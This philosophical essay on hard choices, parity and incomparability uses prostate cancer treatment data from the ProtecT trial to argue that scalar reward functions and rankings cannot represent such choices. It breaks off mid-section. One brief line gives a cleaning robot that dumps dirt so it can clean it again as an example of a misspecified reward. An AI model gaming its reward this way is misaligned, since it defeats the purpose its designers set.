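# Hard choices and the limits of AI decision-making, with treatment decisions in medicine

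## What a hard choice is

Philosophers call a choice between two options hard when neither is better overall but they are not equally good either, even for someone who knows all the facts. Such choices come up when the options serve different values, such as a satisfying career and a well-paid one, or a safer treatment and a more comfortable life. They matter for artificial intelligence because many AI systems make recommendations by ranking options, and it is unclear what a ranking means when no option is best. Medicine is a good place to study the problem because patients often face hard choices and researchers have measured the effects of the options in some detail.

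### A man with early prostate cancer

Suppose a 62-year-old man has a cancer that has not spread beyond his prostate. The first sign was a blood test showing a high level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that tends to rise when something is wrong with the prostate. He can have his prostate removed, or he can have doctors watch the cancer, which is called active monitoring.

The best evidence on his options comes from ProtecT, a British trial. Between 1999 and 2009, 82,429 men aged 50 to 69 took a PSA test, and doctors found localised cancer in 2,664 of them. Of these, 1,643 agreed to be randomly assigned a treatment, with 553 assigned to surgery and 545 to monitoring. (Another 545 were assigned to radiotherapy, but two options are enough to show the structure of the choice.) Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023) reported how the men had fared after a median of 15 years. *Patient-Reported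 Outcomes 12 Years after Localized Prostate Cancer Treatment*, a companion paper by Donovan, Hamdy and colleagues published the same day, reports side effects up to year 12.

| Outcome | Surgery | Active monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Death from prostate cancer (median 15 years) | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| Metastases, i.e. cancer that has spread (median 15 years) | 4.7% | 9.4% |
| Long-term hormone-suppressing treatment (median 15 years) | 7.2% | 12.7% |
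| Daily pads for leaking urine (years 7 to 12) | 18%, rising to 24% | 9–11% |
| Erections firm enough for intercourse (year 7) | 18% | 30% |
| Up at least twice a night to urinate (year 12) | 34% | 47% |

Surgery halved the rate of metastases, but it is less clear whether it also saves lives. The difference between death rates of 2.2% and 3.1% could easily be chance, but only 45 men in the whole trial died of the disease, and the data are consistent with anything from surgery cutting the death rate by more than two-thirds to raising it by 39%. A patient has to weigh this against the leakage and the loss of sexual function, although the sexual difference had mostly gone by year 12, when only 13 to 17% of men in each group could still have intercourse.

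Monitoring also involves regular tests and, often, later treatment. The men had a PSA test every three months in the first year and every six to twelve months after that, and a 50% rise within a year triggered a review. By the end, 61% of the monitoring group had gone on to surgery or radiotherapy, which accounts for most of the leakage in that group. In an exploratory analysis, Donovan and colleagues found that 3% of those who stayed on monitoring used pads, compared with 16% of those who switched. So a man who chooses monitoring is often delaying surgery, at some risk. According to *Strategies adopted by men to deal with uncertainty and anxiety*, an interview study of men in the trial, staff warned them that the cancer might progress unnoticed and the chance of a cure might be lost.

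These numbers are dated. The trial doctors had no modern MRI scans and monitored their patients less closely than doctors do now. A 2026 review, *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance*, warns against applying the estimates directly to low-risk men under today's surveillance. But the trade-off still seems to hold. *Active Surveillance in Low- and Intermediate-Risk Prostate Cancer*, a meta-analysis from the same year, found that one year after surgery, continence had fallen by 17 points and sexual function by 35, on 100-point scales. Both scores barely changed under surveillance.

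### Big choices, painful choices and missing facts

The man's choice is plainly a big one, but its size is not what makes it hard. In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Bryce Goodman (2021) argues that marrying the person you love is a big choice that need not be hard, and that choosing between Italy and Ethiopia for a holiday can be hard even though it is a small choice. Removing a burst appendix is likewise a serious matter, but nobody has to agonise over whether to do it.

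Pain doesn't make a choice hard in this sense either. *Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017), the paper Goodman builds on, mentions cutting off your own arm to save your life. Most people would struggle to do it, but there is little doubt about which option is better.

Missing facts are harder to rule out as the reason the choice is hard, because the cancer patient doesn't know whether his tumour will spread. Goodman suggests testing this by asking whether the choice would still be hard if the person knew everything relevant to it, including what he himself cares about. An investor's choice between two shares fails this test, because if she knew which would earn more, she would buy it.

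Suppose the man could see both of his futures. If the cancer was never going to spread, surgery would do him nearly all harm and he should keep his prostate. But if surgery would leave him wearing incontinence pads from the age of 62 and spare him metastases at 75, he would still have to weigh years of daily nuisance against a grave illness late in life, even though he knew everything that would happen. His real choice is hard both because he doesn't know what will happen and because the outcomes are hard to compare. A better way of predicting which tumours spread would remove part of the difficulty, perhaps a large part, but not all of it. Chang grants that people who face hard choices are usually ignorant of something, but holds that their ignorance need not be what makes the choice hard.

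The remaining choice fits her description of a hard choice. Each option is better in some relevant respects (fewer metastases with one, less leakage and more years of sexual function with the other), and neither seems at least as good as the other overall.

### Better, worse, equal, and the small-improvement test

If neither option is better, it doesn't follow that they are equally good or that the man may as well toss a coin. To explain why, we need to define "better" and "equally good".

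"Better" always means better in some respect. For desserts, that may be taste. For the patient, it is how well a treatment serves the life he wants to lead. One option is better than another if it rates higher in that respect and worse if it rates lower. Equally good options are more than close in value. They are interchangeable in any comparison, so anything better than one is also better than the other.

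Standard theories of rational choice assume that, of any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. This assumption is called completeness. Goodman compares it to weight: one object must be heavier than another, lighter, or the same weight. The small-improvement test is a way to find out whether the worth of two options can be compared in the same way.

Chang makes the argument with desserts. A diner can have lemon sorbet or apple pie, and all that matters is which tastes better to her right now. She tries both and finds neither tastier. To check whether they are equal, she adds whipped cream to the pie, which makes it taste better than the plain pie did. If the plain pie and the sorbet had been equally tasty, the pie with cream would also taste better than the sorbet. But when she tastes them again, she still finds neither better. So the plain pie and the sorbet were not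 equal, and since neither was better, completeness fails for this pair. Ignorance can't explain this, because the diner is the authority on what tastes good to her.

For the test to work, the improvement has to be big enough for her to notice. If one spoonful of cream is too little, she can add another and some cinnamon. The improvement also has to be in the quality she is comparing. Taping a dollar to the plate would make the pie a better deal without making it tastier, so she would no longer be comparing taste.

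The same steps work for the man with cancer:

1. He has gone through the trial's figures with his doctor, and he judges that neither surgery nor monitoring is better for him.
2. His surgeon then offers a refined operation, after which 20% of men need pads at year 12 instead of 24%, with everything else unchanged. (The 20% is invented for the example.) This is clearly better than the operation he was considering before.
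3. He compares the refined operation with monitoring, and he still can't say that surgery is better.
4. Had the original operation and monitoring been equally good, the refined operation would have to be better than monitoring. By his own judgement it isn't, so the two were never equal.

A large enough improvement would settle the choice. An operation that left nobody incontinent or impotent, for example, would persuade many men. The test requires only that some real improvement fail to settle it. By contrast, two surgeons with the same record, waiting time and manner are equal options for a man choosing between them. If one works ten minutes closer to his home, that is enough reason to pick her.

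The argument depends mainly on step 3, which is less certain for the patient than for the diner. The diner only has to consult her own taste. The patient has to judge how much a leak would bother him in ten years, which people may get wrong, and a sceptic can say that he simply hasn't finished thinking. Chang gives an intermediate case, in which a patient must choose between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headache. He is the authority on which hurts more, and he may well find that neither does and that they don't hurt equally either. Chang adds that nobody needs knowledge to act on a judgement like this, only enough confidence given the stakes. That seems right, and it also means that the man with cancer should be a good deal surer of step 3 than the diner is. Philosophers disagree about why the test comes out this way when it does.

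### Preference-sensitive decisions

Doctors call a choice like this one a preference-sensitive decision, meaning a medical decision with more than one reasonable option, where the right option depends on what the patient values. *Differences in treatment choices between prostate cancer patients using a decision aid*, a report on a randomised trial, applies the term to localised prostate cancer because the treatments control the cancer about equally well but differ in their harms, and the guidelines don't strongly recommend any one of them. Clinicians and patients usually make such decisions together, with the clinician bringing the evidence and the patient the values, which is called shared decision-making. Donovan and colleagues presented their results with this in mind. They set no threshold for how large a difference has to be before it counts, because leakage bothers some people much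 more than others, depending on their age, work and social life.

But a preference-sensitive decision isn't always a hard choice. One man can't bear the thought of an untreated cancer inside him, so he has the operation. Another would hate the pads more than anything, so he chooses monitoring. The decision is preference-sensitive because the two men are right to choose differently, but neither faces a hard choice. Shared decision-making works well here because each man's choice follows from his values once they are clear. In a hard choice, even clear values don't determine which option the patient should choose.

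The review *Interventions that Facilitate Shared Decision-Making in Cancers with Active Surveillance* includes a 2004 study by Feldman-Stewart in which 92% of men strongly agreed that they were clear about how much the benefits of treatment mattered to them, and 88% strongly agreed the same about the risks. Yet 47% also strongly agreed that it was hard to decide whether the benefits or the risks were what mattered. Some of them may just have been confused, but one would expect people facing a hard choice to be clear about each value separately and still struggle to weigh the two against each other.

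Many patients don't find this choice hard. *Establishing nurse-led active surveillance for men with localised prostate cancer* records that 529 men in ProtecT declined to have their treatment assigned at random and chose monitoring. Reamer, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Influence of Men's Personality and Social Support on Treatment Decision-Making*, surveyed 160 men around Detroit. The men's median score for difficulty was 2.2 out of 5, and most were highly satisfied and had little regret. Nearly two thirds had already started or finished treatment, which may have affected how they remembered the decision. Men in this cohort also underestimated how long they would live without treatment and overestimated how many years treatment would add, so some may have found the choice easy because they had the facts wrong.

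Other men do struggle. One patient quoted in *Men's experiences of receiving a prostate cancer diagnosis after opportunistic screening* had received the information and three options, and still found it hard to decide. But how difficult a choice feels is poor evidence of whether it is hard in the strict sense. A man may decide quickly between two options when neither is better, or struggle for weeks over a choice that has a right answer. The surveys measured how difficult men found the decision, but not whether a slightly better operation would have changed it, so they don't show how many of these men faced a hard choice in the strict sense.

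### What a ranking could add

The man may now put his question to a machine, which could be a language model or a program built to recommend treatments. A language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It answers a question by making these predictions one after another. Developers usually train it further to give answers that people find helpful.

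A system that scores every option always produces a complete ranking, because any two scores are either equal or one is larger. It will rank surgery above monitoring, rank monitoring above surgery, or call them a tie. If the small-improvement test is sound and this man's judgements are what he takes them to be, all three answers are wrong about him. Goodman concludes that AI can't and shouldn't resolve some choices. That conclusion may be hasty, since a system could get the odds right or help the man find out what he cares about without resolving the choice.

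## Competing explanations of why neither option is better

The man with prostate cancer judges that neither surgery nor monitoring is better for him, and a slightly improved operation doesn't change his mind. Philosophers have at least six explanations for this pattern. They disagree about whether one option is best and he has failed to find it, and the answer affects what a machine could do for him.

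### Ignorance

The simplest explanation is that one option is better, or the two are exactly equal, and the man can't tell which. Philosophers call this view epistemicism. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, calls it a minority position. *Parity versus Ignorance*, which defends the view, notes that philosophers often mention it but rarely argue for it. Forrester (2022) also defends it in *Epistemicism and Commensurability*.

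Epistemicism can explain the small-improvement test without giving up completeness. Suppose you measure a tree against the fence beside it and find that it has grown ten centimetres. You still can't tell whether it is taller than a tree across the valley, although one must be taller unless they are exactly the same height. The diner choosing between apple pie and lemon sorbet may be in the same position. She can tell that cream improves the pie because she is comparing pie with pie. Comparing pie with sorbet may be much harder, and the improvement may be too small for her to tell which is better.

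In *Hard Choices*, Ruth Chang replies that the diner is the authority on her own taste. If she is functioning normally, her judgement settles the matter within a margin of error, so there is nothing left for her to be ignorant of. Chang adds that once we accept that ignorance doesn't explain one hard choice, we have no reason to assume it explains the others.

The epistemicist can appeal to the diner's margin of error. Adding enough cream guarantees that she can tell the two pies apart, but she may still be much worse at comparing pie with sorbet. She also tastes the desserts in turn, so she relies on her memory of the last mouthful. When she reports that neither is tastier, she may only mean that she can't tell.

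Some epistemicists also argue from gradual change. Suppose a cook sweetens a sour pie one grain of sugar at a time until it is clearly tastier than the sorbet. If there is a first pie in the series that is tastier than the sorbet, the diner can't identify it, because she can't tell it from the pie before. So there could be facts about her own taste that she can't know.

It is hard to see what would make the sorbet tastier to someone if no amount of tasting could reveal it. A tape measure would settle the comparison between the trees, but nothing similar exists for desserts. Chang therefore seems to have the stronger argument about taste. Her argument is weaker for the patient, who has less authority over how he will feel in ten years than a diner has over what tastes better to her now. The dessert example shows that a choice can be hard without ignorance, but the patient's choice may still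 be hard because of what he doesn't know.

### No common unit

Another explanation is that the values involved have no common unit of measure. No unit measures both the harm of a year of leakage and the harm of a metastasis, in the way that kilograms measure the weight of any two objects. Such values are "incommensurable" in the strict sense, although many philosophers, including Wang, use the word for hard choices in general.

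Love and friendship provide the best argument that incommensurable values exist. Chang points out that if a single unit measured both children and beach holidays, losing a child would be equivalent to missing some number of holidays, and grief would differ from disappointment only in degree. She thinks incommensurability is widespread, and that cost-benefit analysis and similar methods are therefore inaccurate at best.

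She denies that the lack of a common unit makes choices hard, because we can often rank things without one. We can see that a lifetime's achievement adds more to a life than a slice of pie does. Similarly, a man can know that he would gladly wear an incontinence pad for one day to avoid a metastasis.

This seems to show that incommensurability can't be a complete explanation, though it may be part of one. If a single unit measured everything that mattered to the man, one treatment would always have a higher total or the totals would be equal. So a hard choice seems to require values without a precise common unit, even though many choices between such values are easy.

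### No comparison at all

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, held that the options in a hard choice can't be compared. In the essay collection *Value Incommensurability* (2022), Andersson and Herlitz trace the modern discussion to Raz's 1986 work. Raz took the result of the small-improvement test as the mark of incomparability. He also argued that some relationships depend on a refusal to compare. For example, someone who would consider selling time with his wife at the right price doesn't have quite the kind of marriage that other people have.

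Avoiding betrayal is a good reason not to put a price on a marriage, but that reason doesn't carry over easily to medicine, because a patient betrays nobody by weighing leakage against metastases.

Chang's main objection to incomparability is that people who face a hard choice sometimes rationally conclude that they have more reason to take one option, which is difficult to explain if the options can't be compared. Raz answers with the example of a pear and a banana that are incomparable as desserts. He says that wanting the pear isn't a reason that counts in comparing them, but that it can make choosing the pear rational once the comparison has failed. Chang replies that if the want was relevant, it should have counted from the start, and then the pear was better. If it wasn't relevant, bringing it in changes the question.

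This reply may overlook considerations that count only when the main ones don't decide, as when a clinic sees two equally urgent patients in order of arrival. Raz could say that wants are considerations of this kind. Chang would presumably answer that the clinic has already compared the patients and found them equal, whereas Raz's chooser has found no comparison that holds between the options.

Chang's other arguments also assume that a rational choice needs some positive finding about how the options compare. The economist Amartya Sen proposed a weaker standard, which requires only that the chosen option not be worse than any alternative. Two incomparable options both meet this standard. Chang objects that "not worse" means very little when it is true only because no comparison holds. If she is right, people who choose between incomparable options aren't exercising reason, which is hard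 to believe of someone choosing a career or a cancer treatment. A follower of Sen can say instead that these people have reasoned as far as the available reasons allow.

In 2002 Chang gave a separate argument that the options can be compared. It starts with a good novelist and a good poet, neither of whom seems better than the other. If the novelist got worse in small steps until he was dreadful, he would clearly be worse than the poet, and so comparable with the poet. Chang claims that a small change in one respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If so, the dreadful novelist would stay comparable with the poet as he improved step by step, which means the good novelist is comparable with the poet too.

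Andersson and Herlitz note that several philosophers have questioned Chang's argument. One problem is that as the novelist improves in small steps, one of those steps has to take the novelist from "worse than the poet" to "not worse". So a small step can change how two things compare, and Chang needs a further reason why it can't make them impossible to compare.

### Parity

If two options are comparable, but neither is better and they aren't equally good, they must stand in a fourth relation, which Chang calls parity. In her account, the relation depends on the difference in value between the options. If the difference favours one option, that option is better. If the difference is zero, they are equally good. If it isn't zero but favours neither, they are on a par.

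The sorbet is tart and refreshing and the pie is sweet and comforting, so their difference in tastiness is far from zero but favours neither. Options are typically on a par when they are very different in kind but in the same neighbourhood overall. A thimbleful of sorbet would be worse than a generous slice of pie, because the two are not in the same neighbourhood.

Chang thinks parity sounds odd only because we picture values as quantities like length or weight, where "more", "less" and "equal" cover every case. Pleasures differ in quality as well as amount, so we shouldn't assume the same three relations cover them.

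Critics still find it unclear how one thing can differ from another in goodness without being better or worse. Two towns on the same latitude may be a thousand miles apart, but they don't differ in how far north they are. Chang's appeal to quality explains well enough how a sorbet differs from a pie. Her theory also requires this to be a difference in how good they taste, and it is less clear why it should be.

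Parity also behaves differently from equality. If A is equal to B and B is equal to C, then A is equal to C, which is what logicians mean by calling a relation transitive. Parity isn't transitive, as the desserts show:

1. The plain pie is on a par with the sorbet.
2. The sorbet is on a par with the pie with cream.
3. If parity were transitive, the plain pie would be on a par with the pie with cream.
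4. But the pie with cream is better.

The two pies differ only in the cream, but the sorbet is so unlike either pie that a little cream doesn't decide the comparison. Similarly, the original operation and the refined one may each be on a par with monitoring for the patient, even though the refined operation is clearly better than the original.

So being on a par is different from being roughly tied, and some natural inferences fail. The plain pie can be no worse than the sorbet, and the sorbet no worse than the pie with cream, even though the plain pie is worse than the pie with cream. And if two careers are on a par in every respect except salary, the better-paid one isn't necessarily better overall.

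### Vagueness

John Broome, a moral philosopher, thinks that no fourth relation is needed besides "better", "worse" and "equally good", because "better" is vague. In Andersson and Herlitz's collection, he compares it to "redder". Some colours are definitely redder than a certain reddish orange, others definitely aren't, and some purplish ones are borderline. Nobody concludes that the borderline colours stand in a new relation to the orange.

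Philosophers commonly analyze a vague word by considering all the acceptable ways of making it precise, called its sharpenings. For the patient, on one sharpening of "better overall", a metastasis might be ten times as bad as long-term leakage, and on another, three times as bad (both figures are invented). On each sharpening, surgery is better than, worse than, or exactly as good as monitoring. If all the sharpenings agree, the verdict is definite. If they disagree, it is still true that one of the three relations holds, but there is no fact about which.

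Broome once supported this with a general rule, the collapsing principle, which says that if A is definitely not better than B, but it isn't definite that B is not better than A, then B is definitely better than A. If this were always true, vagueness would leave no room for parity or incomparability. The philosopher Luke Elson found a counterexample. When he chooses a holiday, he prefers any large country to any country that isn't large, and otherwise size doesn't matter to him. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not better than France, but France might be better than Ireland, so by the rule France is definitely better. That would require France to be definitely large. But applying the rule to France and China likewise implies that France is definitely not large, which is a contradiction.

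Broome accepts the counterexample but thinks it contrived, and the rule may still hold in ordinary cases. He now relies more on two other arguments, one of which is about gradual improvement. In a series of operations that runs from much worse than monitoring to much better, the case for surgery should get stronger all the way along. On Broome's view it does, because more and more sharpenings favour surgery. But if there is a stretch where surgery is definitely neither better, worse nor equal, every operation in that stretch seems to compare with monitoring in the same way, even though the later operations are better than the earlier ones.

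Broome's other argument is about making two choices in a row. His example is a student, described by Jean-Paul Sartre, who had to choose in wartime between joining the Free French and staying with his mother, but the argument applies equally well to the patient. On Monday the patient can have the refined operation or monitoring, and he chooses monitoring. On Tuesday the refined operation is no longer available, and he chooses the original operation over monitoring. Neither choice was definitely worse than the alternative, yet he has ended up with the original operation when he could have had a better one.

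On Broome's account, the man definitely made a mistake, because on every sharpening either the refined operation is better than monitoring or monitoring is better than the original operation. There may be no fact about which day he made it. Broome argues that if it were definite that neither option was better and that the two were not equal, it would be hard to show that the man did anything wrong.

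In *Hard Choices*, Chang sets vagueness aside, mostly because a hard choice isn't about how to use a word. She also says that if it were indeterminate what to do, it would always be rational to settle the matter arbitrarily, and the choice would no longer be hard. Her chapter in the collection develops the point with an example. If a man's hair is thinning and it is unclear whether he is bald, we can just declare that he is, and no question remains. But a patient who declares that surgery is better still wonders how the two treatments compare.

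Some defenders of vagueness reply that we feel uneasy about settling a comparison by declaration only when the stakes are high. But Chang gives the example of a teacher comparing two very different finger paintings. Little depends on the answer, and declaring one painting more beautiful still doesn't settle whether it is.

Chang denies that someone who makes the two choices in a row must have made a mistake. People change direction in life, sometimes at a loss, and she thinks rationality must allow this. Her view is plausible for someone who drops one career for another, but less so for a man who accepts a higher risk of leakage on Tuesday than he could have had on Monday and gets nothing in return. Broome's argument raises a difficulty for parity but doesn't refute it.

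### Several reasonable rankings

Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) hold in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion* that one option is better than another if we ought to prefer it. Often there are several permissible ways to weigh the considerations, and each produces its own complete ranking. One option is better than another if it ranks higher in all of them, and two options are equally good if they tie in all of them. When the rankings disagree, neither option is better and they aren't equally good.

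Suppose there are ten reasonable ways for the patient to weigh cancer spread against side effects, and surgery beats monitoring on six of them. The refined operation beats the original on all ten, so it is better than the original. If it beats monitoring on seven, it is closer to being better than monitoring but still isn't better, which is the result of the small-improvement test. If it beat monitoring on nine, Hájek and Rabinowicz might call it "almost better".

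The model therefore allows for the gradual improvement that Broome wanted, without vagueness. Hájek and Rabinowicz grant that Broome could use the same model by treating their rankings as sharpenings, and they don't claim to settle the dispute. Broome still thinks that one of the three usual relations holds and there is no fact about which, whereas they think that none of them holds and the man may reasonably prefer either treatment.

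Hájek and Rabinowicz also give an example in which options can't be ranked even though nothing is vague. In an imaginary society, people have higher standing than their descendants, and two people have equal standing only if they have the same ancestors. One cousin's standing is then neither higher than, lower than nor equal to the other's. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl argue in an unpublished paper that comparative words in ordinary language never leave things unranked in this way. Hájek and Rabinowicz use the example to reply that a language could easily contain a comparative word that does.

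"Almost better" has a surprising property. Take four treatments, A to D, and three reasonable rankings of them:

| | Ranking 1 | Ranking 2 | Ranking 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | C | B | A |
| Second | B | A | D |
| Third | A | D | C |
| Worst | D | C | B |

Each switch, from A to B, B to C and C to D, looks like an improvement because two of the three rankings put the new option higher. But all three rankings put A above D, so after all three switches the patient would have something definitely worse than he started with. If two thirds seems too weak a majority for "almost better", a longer list of options allows a larger one. With 101 options and 100 rankings, each switch can be to an option that 99 rankings put higher, even though all 100 put the last option below the first.

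Hájek and Rabinowicz built the model to address a puzzle in population ethics, in which a series of apparent improvements leads from a population with excellent lives to a vast one whose members have lives barely worth living. They suggest that some of the steps are only almost improvements. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, call the proposal a step forward but argue that it has serious drawbacks as a way to avoid concluding that the vast population is better. Their objection concerns populations, so even if it succeeds, the model could still describe the patient's choice correctly.

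A more worrying problem for medicine is how to choose the rankings. If someone splits one way of weighing into five slightly different ones, the proportions change although nothing about the treatments has. Hájek and Rabinowicz allow some rankings to count for more than others, but they choose these weights to fit value judgements we already accept. So we can't use the weights to work out how close surgery is to being better when that is what we are unsure about. The rankings also have to be reasonable for this man. If he knows that he would hate wearing pads, a ranking based on leakage being trivial may suit another patient but not him.

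### Consequences for a machine

If ignorance is the explanation, a correct complete ranking exists and a machine can try to estimate it. More information about the patient's tumour and about how men like him cope with leakage would help, and the machine could reasonably report a 60% chance that surgery is better for him. More information may help only up to a point, though, since epistemicists, according to *Parity versus Ignorance*, hold that nobody can resolve the ignorance in a hard choice.

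If the treatments have no common unit, that would be a reason not to give each one a precise score, but they could still be ranked. If the options are incomparable, the machine needs a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. It would rank the refined operation above the original and leave monitoring unranked against both. If the options are on a par, the machine needs the same ordering, but with the unranked pairs labeled so that nobody mistakes them for ties or incomparable options.

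On both Broome's view and that of Hájek and Rabinowicz, the machine should keep a set of rankings and call one option better only when every ranking places it higher. It could also report how many rankings favour each option, as long as it doesn't use a series of majority verdicts to move the patient step by step from A to D.

A program could use the same set of rankings on Broome's view and on Hájek and Rabinowicz's, but it would have to explain disagreement among the rankings differently. On Broome's view, it would tell the man that there is no fact about which treatment is better. On Hájek and Rabinowicz's, it would tell him that he can reasonably prefer either one. An epistemicist would want it to tell him that one treatment may well be better but nobody knows which, and this would give him a reason to delay his decision and look for more evidence.

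## How AI systems rank options, and the argument that hard choices defeat them

Most AI systems that choose between options give each option a single number and pick the option with the best one, rather than keeping a set of rankings. Goodman's argument that AI can't settle hard choices starts from this fact.

### The objective function

An objective function is the formula that gives each outcome a number. Engineers call it a reward or utility function if higher numbers are better, and a loss or cost function if lower numbers are better. A model that predicts which tumours will spread, for example, has a loss function that measures how far its predictions are from what happened to past patients. Training adjusts the model to reduce that error.

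In reinforcement learning, a program (the "agent") tries actions and learns which bring the most reward over time. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that the user has to define a reward that encourages the right behaviour. This is easy to get wrong. Goodman mentions a cleaning robot that earns a reward whenever a dirty floor becomes clean. It may dump the dirt and clean it up again, because that earns more than cleaning once.

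Most practical tasks have several objectives, and engineers usually combine them into one number with a weighted sum, a form of scalarisation. In Wang's example, a self-driving car's software scores the possible paths at every moment by adding up weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use, then takes the path with the best score. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios. According to Wang, nobody claims that these weights express a defensible view of how to share out risk on the road.

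The same method works for the 62-year-old man with prostate cancer. To keep it simple, suppose that only two outcomes matter to him: metastases, as reported by Hamdy and colleagues, and daily pads for leakage, as reported by Donovan and colleagues. Each treatment gets a penalty, and the lower penalty wins:

penalty = w × (% with metastases) + (% using pads)

The weight w is how many percentage points of leakage count as much as one percentage point of metastases. For leakage, I use the highest figure reported for each group between years 7 and 12, which is 24% after surgery and 11% under monitoring.

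| Weight | Surgery | Monitoring | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 2 | 2 × 4.7 + 24 = 33.4 | 2 × 9.4 + 11 = 29.8 | Monitoring |
| w = 4 | 4 × 4.7 + 24 = 42.8 | 4 × 9.4 + 11 = 48.6 | Surgery |

The medical facts are the same in both rows. The recommendation changes when the weight w passes about 2.8, where 4.7 × w equals 13, so whoever sets the weight in effect chooses the treatment.

The flipping point depends on uncertain facts. The trial data are consistent with surgery cutting the rate of metastases by about 24% to 71%, which would put the flipping point anywhere from roughly 5.8 down to 1.9. A larger trial could narrow that range, but it couldn't show whether the man's own weight is 2 or 4.

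Now bring in the refined operation from the small-improvement test, after which 20% of men need pads instead of 24%. At a weight of 2 its penalty is 29.4, which just beats monitoring. Across all the possible weights, there are three ranges:

- Below about 1.9, monitoring beats both operations.
- Between about 1.9 and 2.8, monitoring beats the original operation but loses to the refined one.
- Above about 2.8, both operations beat monitoring.

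At each of the two boundaries, only one operation ties with monitoring. No weight reproduces the man's judgement that neither operation was better or worse than monitoring. A more complex formula would also fail to reproduce it if it gave each treatment a single number.

### When one number can represent a goal

Many people who work on reinforcement learning assume that a single number is enough to represent any goal. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of one numerical signal over time. *Reinforcement Learning* points out that whether this is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means.

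Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what has to be true of a goal for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, where a history is everything that an agent observes and does. The preferences also cover gambles, such as a 50% chance of one history and a 50% chance of another. A reward function can represent these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

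1. Completeness: of any two histories or gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if he likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then he likes A at least as much as C.
3. Independence: if he prefers A to B, he also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds.
4. Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
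5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a fixed factor, γ (gamma), which depends on the step but not on the futures.

The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded modern utility theory in the 1940s. If a person's preferences meet these conditions, there is a utility function for which the person always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. The function's zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

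That utility may depend on the whole history, and the fifth condition makes it possible to build it up one step at a time:

u(a step, then the rest) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(the rest)

Here u is utility and r is the reward for the step. Researchers call such a reward "Markov", meaning it depends only on the latest experience.

Some goals don't fit this form. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that no Markov reward can express certain tasks in certain environments. Bowling and colleagues discuss an example in which an agent should take different actions in two situations, but it doesn't matter which action it takes in which situation. The right reward in the second situation depends on what the agent did in the first. Adding memory to the agent's description of its situation solves this problem.

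Independence can also fail, as Bowling and colleagues show for goals that come with a limit. In an invented medical example, a hospital wants the drug that relieves the most pain while keeping the average risk of a serious side effect under 1%. It prefers a mild drug with a 0.9% risk to a strong drug with a 1.5% risk, because the strong drug exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether each patient gets the drug or a harmless placebo. The average risks drop to 0.45% and 0.75%, both within the limit, so the hospital now prefers the strong drug. This reversal breaks the independence condition, although the hospital's policy is easy to understand.

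Completeness is the condition that matters most here, because hard choices violate it. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) conclude that a reward function can only encode goals that exclude incomparable or incommensurable values. Two of the three work at Google DeepMind, and David Abel also co-wrote *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, so people inside the field recognise the limit. The three researchers want others in the field to know what they lose by using rewards and to consider other ways of describing goals, but they don't propose giving up rewards.

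Their conclusion conflates completeness, the condition that excludes hard choices, with having a common unit of measure. A patient could rank all treatments by survival and use comfort only to break ties, which gives a complete ranking with no exchange rate between the two. Of the five conditions, continuity excludes this refusal to trade, because it requires some chance of dying to be worth taking for a little more comfort.

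To the objection that real people break these conditions all the time, Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's goals are different from his behaviour in pursuing them, and that their theorem is about goals someone could express rationally. This is a good reply when someone acts against his own preferences by mistake, but it doesn't cover a man who has thought carefully about two treatments and still has no preference.

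### Keeping the objectives separate

A system can keep its objectives separate instead of adding them together, and list the options that can't be improved on one objective without loss on another. These options are known as the Pareto front. Surgery leads to fewer metastases and monitoring to less leakage, so both are on the front. If the refined operation becomes available, the original one drops off, because the refined operation is equally good against metastases and causes less leakage. This is useful even when the remaining choice is hard, since nobody has to consider the original operation.

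Which options are on the Pareto front depends on which objectives are included. In ProtecT, 5.0% of the radiotherapy group developed metastases, and 3 to 8% used pads between years 7 and 12. Radiotherapy beats monitoring on both measures, so if these are the only objectives, monitoring is not on the front. Adding faecal leakage as an objective puts monitoring back on the front, because by year 12 it affected 12% of the radiotherapy group, compared with 6% in the other groups.

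Small differences can also matter too much. With only metastases and pads on the list, surgery stays on the front because 26 men in its group developed metastases, compared with 27 in the slightly smaller radiotherapy group. That difference could easily be due to chance.

The front also doesn't show whether a choice is hard. Consider three cases in which both options are on it:

- An invented treatment cuts the rate of metastases from 9.4% to 1% and raises pad use from 11% to 11.1%. Almost any patient would take it over monitoring, but monitoring stays on the front because it is slightly better for leakage.
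- A patient's weight happens to be exactly at the flipping point of about 2.8, so surgery and monitoring are equally good for him.
- The man in the example finds neither treatment better, and a small improvement doesn't change this.

Wang gives the example of a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Preventing the Holocaust is clearly preferable, but each option is better in one respect, so an algorithm that only looks for Pareto-optimal options would keep both. Such an algorithm also can't distinguish ties from hard choices. In Wang's second example, a shopper can have three apples and four oranges or one apple and seven oranges. Both bundles are on the Pareto front whether the shopper is indifferent between them or finds the choice hard.

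Wang acknowledges that the front isn't meant to produce the final decision, but he objects that no later step in the usual process makes these distinctions either. A system that then applies a weighted sum gets a winner or a tie, and one that passes the list to a person does so whether the choice is easy or hard.

### Goodman's argument, step by step

Goodman's argument can be set out as follows:

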